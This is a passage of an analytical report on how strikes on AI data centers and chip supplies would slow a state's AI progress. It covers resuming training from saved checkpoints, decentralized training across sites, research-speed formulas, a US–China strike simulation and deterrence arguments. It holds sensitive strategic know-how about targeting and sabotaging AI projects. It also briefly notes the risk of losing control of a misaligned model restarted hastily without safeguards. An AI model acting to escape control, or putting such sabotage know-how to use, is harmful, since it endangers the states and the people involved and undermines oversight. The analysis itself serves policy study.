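The resumed model would be well behind its rivals by the time it was finished. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a typical frontier run would become almost six times larger in 400 days.

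### Stopping early

Instead of waiting 400 days, the state could stop pretraining and post-train the unfinished model. It should lower the learning rate first, for a reason that "Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing" expresses in a formula for the loss:

L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far and measures how much training the model has had. S₂ grows as the learning rate falls and training continues at the lower rate. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. If the run had kept its learning rate constant until day 60, S₂ would be zero and the model would have none of the improvement in the last term, whereas it would already have part of it if the rate had been falling gradually since the start.

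Marin plans to spend 20 percent of its tokens on mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. In the example, mid-training of that length would take 200 days on hardware a tenth as fast as the original cluster. A shorter stage that would take five days on the original cluster would take 50 days on the slower hardware.

With the shorter final stage, the model would have received 65 percent of the planned compute. At Epoch AI's growth rate, frontier runs used that amount about three months earlier. The model would probably be somewhat worse than this suggests, because its developers chose its size for a longer run. Developers rarely publish tests of fully post-trained models from abandoned runs, so the estimate is based only on compute. By this estimate, an attack late in pretraining might reduce the model's quality only modestly, provided the state has the chips for post-training.

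The state can stop early and still resume the run later if it lowers the learning rate on a copy of the model and keeps the day-60 checkpoint untouched. "Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models" proposes "infinite" schedules based on the same idea, which hold the learning rate constant while training continues and lower it only when someone needs a finished model.

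### Training at several sites at once

The surviving chips may be spread across many sites, none large enough to continue the run alone. *Agora* (2026) lists the assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and hardware that seldom fails and belongs to one operator. After an attack, a state may have none of these.

The network links between sites are the largest obstacle, because in ordinary training all sites would have to exchange their gradients at every step. Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

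DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, makes these exchanges rare. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on different text for a set number of steps, up to several hundred. It then sends in only the total change to its weights. With M sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where θ_old is the shared weights at the start of the round and θ_m is the weights at site m after its local steps. An "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

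Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and ends the round at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. The outer optimizer also uses earlier rounds, and if they moved the weight in the same direction, it moves the weight a little further, perhaps to 0.90. This works better than plain averaging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for even better ways to combine the sites' work, using methods developed for merging separately trained models.

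With 500 local steps, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of performance in the original experiments. But all the sites still have to send their changes at the same moment and wait. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. It also sends the changes at 4 bits per parameter.

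#### Continuing when a site fails

In both versions, one slow or damaged site holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that weakness by having a central program collect fragments from whichever sites are ready. The program gives more weight to fragments from sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can later copy the current state from another site and rejoin.

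The team at Google simulated a system of 1.2 million chips with at least one failure every minute. When the chips were divided into eight separate groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on text with both methods (69.8 and 69.7).

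The design would suit a state under repeated attack because training can continue after a whole site is lost, and each remaining site has a nearly current copy of the model. The central program is small enough to run on ordinary processors, but the state would need a backup for it elsewhere.

Training can also use whatever chips become available. In one test, four groups of chips worked throughout and up to twelve more joined for part of the run, which cut the training time by 38 percent without lowering the scores. Another test combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, some of them 18 percent slower than the fastest. The faster groups didn't wait for the slower ones, and the model did as well as when they did.

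In the most realistic test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the regions were connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits a second and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over such links.

### The quality lost by training apart

Google's results suggest that training a model across separate groups of machines barely reduces its performance. In Douillard's comparison, models trained this way averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 percent. Douillard and colleagues found similar results for models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with eight groups, and say the method performs better relative to conventional training as models grow.

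Other evidence is less favorable. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. That would lengthen the example run from 400 days to 600. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), which comes closest to the case of a state pooling its surviving machines, reports a larger loss of quality. Researchers trained one small model across three supercomputers with different hardware and separate queues. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 when trained in one place. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The system still handled interruptions well. Sites left the run four times, and the system didn't lose any training text or use any twice.

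Part of the gap may be because the three supercomputers exchanged data only every 1,000 steps, whereas Google's groups refreshed each fragment every 24. With two sites, *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 34.1 for ordinary training, 35.4 when the sites exchanged data every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they did so every 512. With four sites, however, exchanging every 128 steps did slightly better than ordinary training, so differences this small may be partly due to chance. A state would do best to exchange data as often as its links allow.

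#### The largest runs so far

The best-documented large model trained over the internet is Covenant-72B, which took contributions from anyone who wanted to join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes it as broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a larger model with China Mobile in July 2025, over ordinary connections of 1 gigabit per second. The company also said in the release that it had begun to retrain the model in public.

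| Run | Parameters | Connection | Reported cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet | Exchanges took 7 of every 45 minutes |
| Google's four-region run | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Almost none in Google's tests of the method |
| Consilience | 40 billion | Internet | Still in training in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet | Broadly competitive with ordinary training |
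| DiLoCoX-107B (0G Labs) | 107 billion | 1 gigabit a second | No independent measurement |

These runs were far below the frontier in compute as well as in size. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of the example run. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest active network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 1/300 the rate of a leading data center. That network would need seven years to complete the remaining 40 percent of the example run.

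Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale but that volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, a tenth of what the example run still needs. A state can requisition chips rather than rely on volunteers, but it would still have to overcome the practical obstacles that *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes, such as firewalls and incompatible software at institutions that no single operator controls.

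### Private links and the open internet

A company that connects its own data centers can avoid most of these compromises. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run across 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The links would carry 6 petabits a second, 600,000 times as much as a 10-gigabit business connection. The sites could then exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, and a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build.

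Developers have already taken steps toward training across multiple sites. Epoch AI notes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, that NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and that Microsoft plans a network of distant sites. Distant sites, unlike nearby buildings, could probably keep training after an attack on one of them. Epoch AI's design connects the sites in a ring, so if one were destroyed, the rest could still communicate through the remaining links. Losing two sites that are not neighbors would cut the ring into separate parts.

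If a state loses its best-connected sites, the remaining ones may have only ordinary network links between them. Slower hardware makes this less of a problem because each step takes longer, which leaves more time to send data. Suppose the example run trains a model with 5 trillion parameters in 500,000 steps. The table shows the connection speed each site needs in each direction for the transfers to keep up with training.

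| Method | At the original speed (gigabits a second) | On hardware a tenth as fast (gigabits a second) |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients at every step, 16 bits | 4,600 | 460 |
| One of 24 fragments at every step, 16 bits | 190 | 19 |
| One of 24 fragments at every step, 4 bits | 48 | 5 |

With the last method, the slower hardware needs no more bandwidth than the fastest links in Google's four-region run provided. Commercial data centers could supply that, but the home connections in Epoch AI's example would be about 80 times too slow. Nobody has reported training a model this large with so little communication, and the model's quality might suffer.

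### How small a site can be

In DiLoCo and its successors, every site holds a complete model and its own optimizer state. With Adam, each site therefore needs as much memory as full fine-tuning does. That means at least 15 servers of eight H200 chips each for the example model with 1 trillion parameters, or 71 for one with 5 trillion. Smaller sites can't join this kind of training, but they could still run a finished model or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

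Engineers can lower this minimum by splitting the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. The sites must then pass intermediate results to each other throughout every step. Epoch AI describes a method that compresses these results up to 100 times, which the company Pluralis developed and used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models suit this approach better, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the computation but only doubles the data to send.

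When a model's layers are split between sites, training stops if one site fails, unless another site holds the same layers. *PowerScale* (2026) calls this kind of split inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks, where delays range from tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Where power is short, it favors giving each site a complete copy of the model.

A state with many small groups of servers could instead truck them to one building with enough power and fast switches. Yandex said it moved its supercomputers after the strikes of October 2026. The larger cluster would be much easier to train on, but a single strike could again destroy it.

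## How much capability does a state lose when only hardware is destroyed?

A state that loses chips but keeps its files and staff still has its best model, which is just as capable as before the attack. The amount of work the state can do with that model falls roughly in proportion to the chips lost. Its progress toward better models also slows, though researchers disagree about by how much.

### The best model and the work it can do

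Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which makes it useful for rough estimates of these losses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 167, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year.

A state that keeps the weights of such a model keeps all 167 points. If it lost them but kept the previous version, it might lose only a little capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. A state that lost all its private models could download the best open-weight one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, which is about five points at the recent rate.

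The loss of work is much larger, and the state probably has little spare capacity to offset it. Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

A state can choose to use its surviving chips for research instead of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025 and half for inference. If a similar company lost 90 percent of its chips, it would have a tenth of its former research compute if it kept that split, or a fifth if it stopped serving customers. A company would rarely choose to stop, but a government at war might order it to.

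### A formula for the speed of research

Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A simple one for AI is

P = C^a × L^(1−a)

P is the speed of progress, C is the compute available for research and L is research labor. All three equal 1 before the attack. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on compute.

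If an attack destroys 90 percent of the research compute and harms none of the researchers, C falls to 0.1 and L stays at 1, so progress slows to 0.1^a of its former speed. That is 32 percent if a = 0.5 and 13 percent if a = 0.9.

| Compute destroyed | Speed if a = 0.5 (percent) | Speed if a = 0.7 (percent) | Speed if a = 0.9 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 71 | 62 | 54 |
| 90 percent | 32 | 20 | 13 |
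| 99 percent | 10 | 4 | 1.6 |

In this formula, extra labor can always make up for lost compute, but the amount needed depends heavily on a. After losing 90 percent of its compute, the state would need ten times as much labor to regain its former speed if a = 0.5, and a billion times as much if a = 0.9.

Company spending gives a rough estimate of a. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimizes its costs, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If the rest counts as compute, a is about 0.67, and losing 90 percent of compute would slow progress to 22 percent of its former speed.

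Anthropic's accounts also suggest that a is above 0.5. Epoch AI, using press reports, puts the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. For a to be below 0.5, research staff would have had to cost more than $4.1 billion, leaving less than $1.5 billion for serving customers and everything else. These figures are projections from late in the year, and they describe a company that, unlike a state under attack, could buy as much compute as it could afford.

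The formula also assumes that the attack doesn't reduce labor, although AI systems now do some of the research and run on chips themselves. Suppose compute for experiments has an exponent of 0.5, and human and AI researchers have 0.25 each. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the chips for both experiments and AI researchers, progress falls to 0.1^0.75, or 18 percent, instead of 32 percent. The exponent for AI researchers is unknown because companies don't publish what they spend on running them, but it is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

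### When labor cannot replace compute

The simple formula assumes a particular degree of flexibility between compute and labor. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) made the same assumption about compute and scientists, then tested whether the data fit a higher or lower degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula for research effort:

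F = (γ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution, matters more. It measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to the simple one. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments fairly easily, for example by choosing more carefully which ones to run. When σ is below 1, they can't, because every promising idea eventually needs a large test. At σ = 0, the scarcer input alone determines the pace of research.

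The table shows research effort for γ = 0.5, as a percentage of its level before the attack.

| σ | 90 percent of compute lost | 90 percent of compute lost, ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46 | 350 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

At the higher values of σ, a state could recover completely, or even progress faster than before, by using its surviving model as thousands of extra researchers, but at the lower values those researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for chips.

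Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is based on how these companies divided their spending between compute and labor as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by spending a larger share on compute, compute and labor are substitutes.

They then tried a version that counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. Each operation became cheaper, but the models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on compute, which in this version suggests that they had no good alternative to such experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

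The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. They based that ratio on a report about OpenAI in 2024, and they warn that if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include employees who do no research.

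If the second version is right, a state could protect its research by designing smaller models. With a tenth of the compute, it could still run as many experiments as before if the models it was designing took a tenth as much compute to train. But what works in small models may not help large ones as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 a year at small scale.

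### Whether progress can feed on itself

A better model can help design better algorithms, which lead to an even better model. If this loop were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating without any new chips or researchers, and a state that had lost most of its hardware might recover quickly. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining and estimate how strong the loop would have to be.

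They assume that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, because the two have grown at about the same rate. In Epoch AI's data, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a gain of about 15 percent adds a full point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

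The actual effect seems smaller. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score rose by 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

On this evidence, a state's progress would slow over time if its number of chips stayed fixed. If compute and labor are poor substitutes, the loop would be even weaker after an attack, because a better AI researcher would still have to wait for experiments. The estimate is very rough, though, and a model a few generations better might cross the threshold.

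The same figures can be used to roughly estimate how much the surviving weights contribute to research. Suppose AI researchers run on the state's best private model, and the state has to replace it with an open-weight model that scores five points lower. At 9 percent per point, research productivity would fall by about a third, on top of any loss from the missing chips.

### What a tenth of the compute means for the next model

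Epoch AI's data also imply that a tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points. If a state retrained a model from scratch with the same algorithms on a tenth of the compute, the model would therefore score about 15 points lower than one its old cluster could have produced, a gap of roughly a year of progress at the frontier. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one or two years.

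Better algorithms could eventually close the gap. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, which adds about seven points. With research at 32 percent of its former speed, the gain would be about 2.3 points a year, and at 13 percent it would be 0.9. With better algorithms alone, the state would need more than six years to match its surviving model with a new one in the first case, and about 17 years in the second.

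Instead of simply waiting that long, a state could train for longer, as in the earlier example of the 100-day run, or add replacement chips. But given this arithmetic, training the surviving model further would probably be the better use of scarce hardware at first.

The surviving model could also help make the remaining chips more productive, for example by rewriting the chip-specific kernels. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these gains are limited. If the kernels already reach 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, perfect ones could only double the output, which would offset a small part of a 90 percent loss.

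### How companies divide their research compute

The effect of an attack depends on which research it stops. Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments and other preparation rather than on final training runs. The table shows Denain and Wu's findings for OpenAI and for two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs (percent) |
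|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs went to a single video model whose cost it did not disclose. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12 percent. Denain and Wu also measured shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

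Suppose a company spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs, and an attack destroys only the cluster it uses for them. With a = 0.5, the simple formula puts research at 95 percent of its former speed, although the company would have no cluster for its next large model. If the company ran its experiments in the same buildings, the attack would stop most of the research too. These figures don't show where the experiments ran.

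A state that falls behind may need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works from its rivals. Denain and Wu list several ways to do this, including reading publications, studying a rival's model and training on its output. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even if a developer instantly understood a rival's new model, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the rival kept advancing.

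### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A 2026 simulation estimates how long destroying AI chips would delay superintelligence in the United States or China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.

The simulation starts from the effective compute needed to train such a system. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the operations an algorithm needs doubles it. The growth of world compute comes from a published forecast, and most of the data on each country's share and cluster sizes come from Epoch AI. China's share falls from about 14 percent at the start to 9 percent by the time of the strike, on the assumption that tighter controls reduce its supply of foreign chips. A model from the AI Futures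 Project, a forecasting group, then calculates how quickly the available compute improves algorithms. The delay is how much later a country reaches the target with the strikes than without them.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing chips | Very little delay |
| The main chip factories and packaging plants | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, which shrinks as superintelligence comes closer |
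| Existing chips and factories together | A similar peak, but the delay shrinks more slowly |
| The same, followed by 90 percent of all new chips every month | The longest delay |

If launched in the last year before the country would have reached superintelligence, none of these attacks delays it by more than three years. Across all the cases, the simulated delays range from roughly one to five years.

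#### Why destroying existing chips does so little

The first result follows from how fast the stock of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. The next table applies that rate to a state with one unit of compute at the time of the attack.

| Units of compute | Right after the attack | One year later | Two years later |
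|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| 90 percent of chips destroyed, deliveries continue as planned | 0.1 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 90 percent of chips destroyed, deliveries cut by 90 percent | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 90 percent of chips destroyed, no deliveries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If chip deliveries continue, the state regains the compute it had before the attack within about six and a half months, and after two years it has 92 percent of what it had planned. If deliveries also fall by 90 percent, its compute stays almost two years behind the plan. Destroying factories therefore sets the state back much more than destroying data centers, if the attack comes before the state has installed the chips it needs.

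#### What the defender can do

In the simulation, the defending government can also take nine tenths of the country's surviving compute, and of all new compute, and give it to the leading AI company. The company then stops serving customers, which had taken up 37 percent of its compute, and uses everything for research. This almost cancels the delay from an attack on both chips and factories. After a milder attack on factories alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked.

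That is possible because others hold most AI chips, at least for now. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less for a government to take over. The simulation also assumes that the transfer happens in the same month as the attack. In practice, the chips would belong to many owners, and engineers would have to connect sites that were not designed to work together.

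#### Assumptions about progress and weights

In the simulation, the state keeps all its past progress in algorithms. This is reasonable if the staff, code and experiment records survive, but a state that lost many of its researchers would take longer to recover. The simulation also covers only chips and chip production. IAPS's review of the case for strikes lists energy infrastructure as another possible target, and a state without power could not use its surviving chips.

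The published account does not model the loss of weights. In the simulation, surviving chips can immediately run AI researchers, which requires a surviving model good enough for the work. The state would lose more time if it first had to retrain such a model or make do with an open-weight one. The three-year maximum therefore applies to a state that kept its weights or could quickly obtain a good substitute.

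Another assumption is that construction goes ahead as planned. Private investors would be reluctant to fund new data centers that an enemy might bomb, so the government might have to pay for them. If it couldn't, the state's position would be closer to those in the lower rows of the table above, and the delay would be longer.

The result depends most on how algorithms improve. In the simulation, AI research becomes so fast near the end that losing chips delays it for only a limited time. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback loop is not yet that strong, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that a shortage of compute could block it altogether. If either finding holds in later years, an attack would cause a longer delay, although superintelligence would also be further away to begin with. The simulation is useful for comparing attacks, but its figures in years are much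 less certain.

### How a frozen model loses rank

A model that nobody improves keeps its abilities, but other models overtake it. The table shows this for a model that scores 167, level with the best in the world on the day of the attack, assuming that the best closed models keep gaining 15 points a year and that open-weight models stay four months behind them.

| Time since the attack | Frozen model | Best closed model elsewhere | Best open-weight model |
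|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 167 | 162 |
| 4 months | 167 | 172 | 167 |
| 1 year | 167 | 182 | 177 |
| 2 years | 167 | 197 | 192 |

Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, at about 152, which is 15 points below GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later. A frozen model could therefore fall behind faster than the table suggests.

The attack itself might slow this race. American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023. If the United States were attacked, progress elsewhere would probably continue from a lower level, and the frozen American model might stay ahead for longer. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. At that average, and with no further American progress, the frozen model would still at least match the best Chinese one seven months after the attack.

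Losing rank matters more for some tasks than for others. A model that translates documents or maintains software is as useful as before, even if rivals have better models. But a model used against rivals becomes less valuable as theirs improve. Its cyberattacks, for instance, may stop working once defenders have used newer models to find and repair the weaknesses they exploit.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI power to air power, where a small fleet of the latest fighters should do well against a larger fleet that is several generations older. They propose measuring a country's AI power by its total compute and by the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. A state that lost 90 percent of its chips would immediately lose 90 percent of its compute, but its model counts would stay the same. It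 would then drop out of the newest generation when its rivals released their next models, and out of the last three after two more rounds of releases. The comparison with fighters has limits, because a state can't copy a fighter for free but can download another country's open-weight model.

### What a private backup is worth once a free model equals it

At the rates in the table, the best open-weight model catches up with the frozen one after about four months. From then on, a state that had lost its weights could download a model with the same overall score. The backup's advantage in general ability is therefore about five points on the day of the attack and zero four months later.

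The lead of closed models over open-weight ones lasts longer for some uses. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the cyber capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. An overall score can also hide differences that matter to a particular state. Its own model may work better in a minority language, or may have been trained on classified documents that were not used to train any public model.

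A private backup has other advantages that benchmarks don't measure. Its owner knows how it was trained and can be more confident that nobody has hidden unwanted behavior in it. An enemy can study an open-weight model for weaknesses but may never have seen the private one. The state's software and staff already work with its own model, and switching during a crisis would take time. The state can also continue its earlier work instead of adapting someone else's if the backup includes the base model and the full training state.

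The four-month lag depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so an attack on Chinese clusters would slow the companies that produce them. An attack on American clusters could also slow those companies if, as American officials claim, they rely on the output of American models to train their own. Governments might also restrict new releases during a war. A private backup is insurance against free models no longer being released.

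A free model may even be the better choice for a state with few chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, then a year after the attack the state could download a model about as good as its frozen one but able to run on a single consumer card instead of a server. It could then retire the old model and get far more done by using ordinary computers.

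### States that can and cannot replace their chips

OpenAI's growth shows how quickly a well-funded buyer can acquire chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing power equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Losing 90 percent of that last total would have left it with about 174,000, roughly what it had in the spring of 2024, and it grew from that level to 1.74 million in about 19 months. A state with money and willing suppliers could perhaps do the same in a similar time, or faster if it took over chips already on order for other customers. It would also need buildings and power, and would have to prevent further attacks.

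A state under sanctions has far fewer sources of replacement chips. Russia would struggle to replace even Yandex's older ones. China can make its own, but not nearly enough. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips.

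Smuggling can replace some of the lost chips, but only on a limited scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about 16 times as much on compute in 2026. Smuggling routes would also be watched more closely after a government lost its clusters.

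For such a state, sanctions have much the same effect as destroyed factories. If sanctions cut its deliveries by 90 percent, it would have about a third of its original compute a year after the attack, while a state with normal deliveries would have more than twice its original compute. The sanctioned state's surviving model would be just as good on the first day, but the state would have to rely on that model and any new free ones for much longer.

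## Does the survival of weights defeat the purpose of striking clusters?

If the weights survive, an attack meant to take away a model that a state already has fails. An attack meant to prevent the state's next model, or only to gain time, can still partly succeed. A state may also threaten a strike in the hope of never carrying it out, because the threat alone might keep the other state from racing ahead.

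### Stopping the use of an existing model

Destroying a rival's training clusters does little to stop it from using a model it has already trained, because one surviving server can run the model for some tasks. If the attack also destroys most of the rival's other AI chips, the model can do much less work. Whether that helps the attacker depends on which use of the model it fears.

CNAS lists five ways in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) could shift power between the United States and China. For each, the table shows the likely result if a state lost most of its AI chips but kept the weights. These results are inferences from how much computing each use needs.

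| How AGI could shift power | After the loss of most chips |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | Mostly lost until the state rebuilds, since growth needs the model at work in millions of jobs |
| Influence over the information environment | Partly kept, because a few hundred servers can write a great deal of text |
| New military capabilities | Partly kept, because a cyberattack or a weapon design may need only a few good runs |
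| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | The danger remains wherever a copy can run |
| Political effects at home and abroad | Hard to predict, and the attack would have political effects of its own |

Such an attack would do the most damage to peaceful uses of the model and less to some of the military uses that the attacker probably fears most. It could even increase the risk of losing control of the model, because an owner who restarts a dangerous model in a hurry on borrowed machines may leave out safeguards that the original site had.

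### Preventing the next model

Training a new frontier model requires a large cluster, so destroying the clusters delays it. Surviving weights shorten the delay, because the old model can help with research and help train its successor. If the attack interrupts a training run, a recent copy of the full training state shortens the delay further.

Suppose again that a run would take 100 days and that the replacement hardware is a tenth as fast. The table shows how much later than planned the run would finish.

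| Day of the attack | Delay with an up-to-date offsite copy | Delay with no offsite copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 720 days | 920 days |
| 60 | 360 days | 960 days |
| 95 | 45 days | 995 days |
| Just after the run ends | None | 1,000 days |

If the owner has no offsite copy, an attack causes a slightly longer delay the later it comes, so the attacker loses nothing by waiting. With an offsite copy, the delay shrinks as the run goes on and reaches zero when it ends. These figures cover only pretraining. The state would also need chips for post-training, so an attack on the last day would still delay it somewhat.

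To prevent the next model altogether, the attacker would have to stop the state from rebuilding for as long as the attacker fears that model. That would be difficult even if every copy of the weights were gone, because the staff could train a new model from scratch once they had enough chips.

### Gaining time

A strike can cause a worthwhile delay even if every file survives. In IAPS's review of the case for strikes, Oscar Delaney counts sabotage by China as successful if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a complete six-month halt would nearly close the gap. A state that kept its weights would not halt completely, but the 2026 simulation of strikes found delays of roughly one to five years.

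The value of the delay depends on how the attacker uses it. An attacker that hopes to catch up can do so only if its own clusters survive the retaliation. If it wants to negotiate a joint slowdown, it has to persuade the government of the country it has just attacked.

A more promising use of the delay is AI safety research. Surviving weights help with this, because researchers can keep studying the existing model while nobody has the hardware to train a much stronger one. But a state that has fallen behind might use its remaining chips to catch up and neglect safety, in which case the delay would achieve little.

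### The case for deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain a race to superintelligence. Their case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has four steps:

- A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others, or could lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival.
- Rivals can sabotage an AI project fairly easily. Their options run from espionage through covert and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers.
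- Rivals who fear for their survival will therefore act before a bid for dominance succeeds.
- A state that expects this will not make the bid.

Surviving weights mainly weaken the second step, and mostly where it relies on physical attacks, the most violent option. A missile strike leaves offsite copies intact, while covert sabotage of a training run can damage the model itself, and the backups then preserve the damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider physical attacks likely unnecessary because they expect milder sabotage to be enough. The survival of weights after a bombing therefore does not refute their argument, but it weakens the threat that a state would fall back on if milder sabotage failed.

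A simple calculation shows how much this matters for deterrence. Suppose a state gains G from racing ahead if nobody attacks. If a rival does attack, the state suffers a loss K but keeps something worth S because its weights survive. If r is the probability of an attack and holding back is worth zero, racing pays on average when

(1 − r) × G + r × (S − K) > 0

or, rearranged,

r < G / (G + K − S)

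The table gives the probability of attack above which the state should hold back, with G set at 100. All the values are illustrations.

| What the attack costs the state | Weights lost (S = 0) | Weights survive (S = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly data centers (K = 50) | 67 percent | 83 percent |
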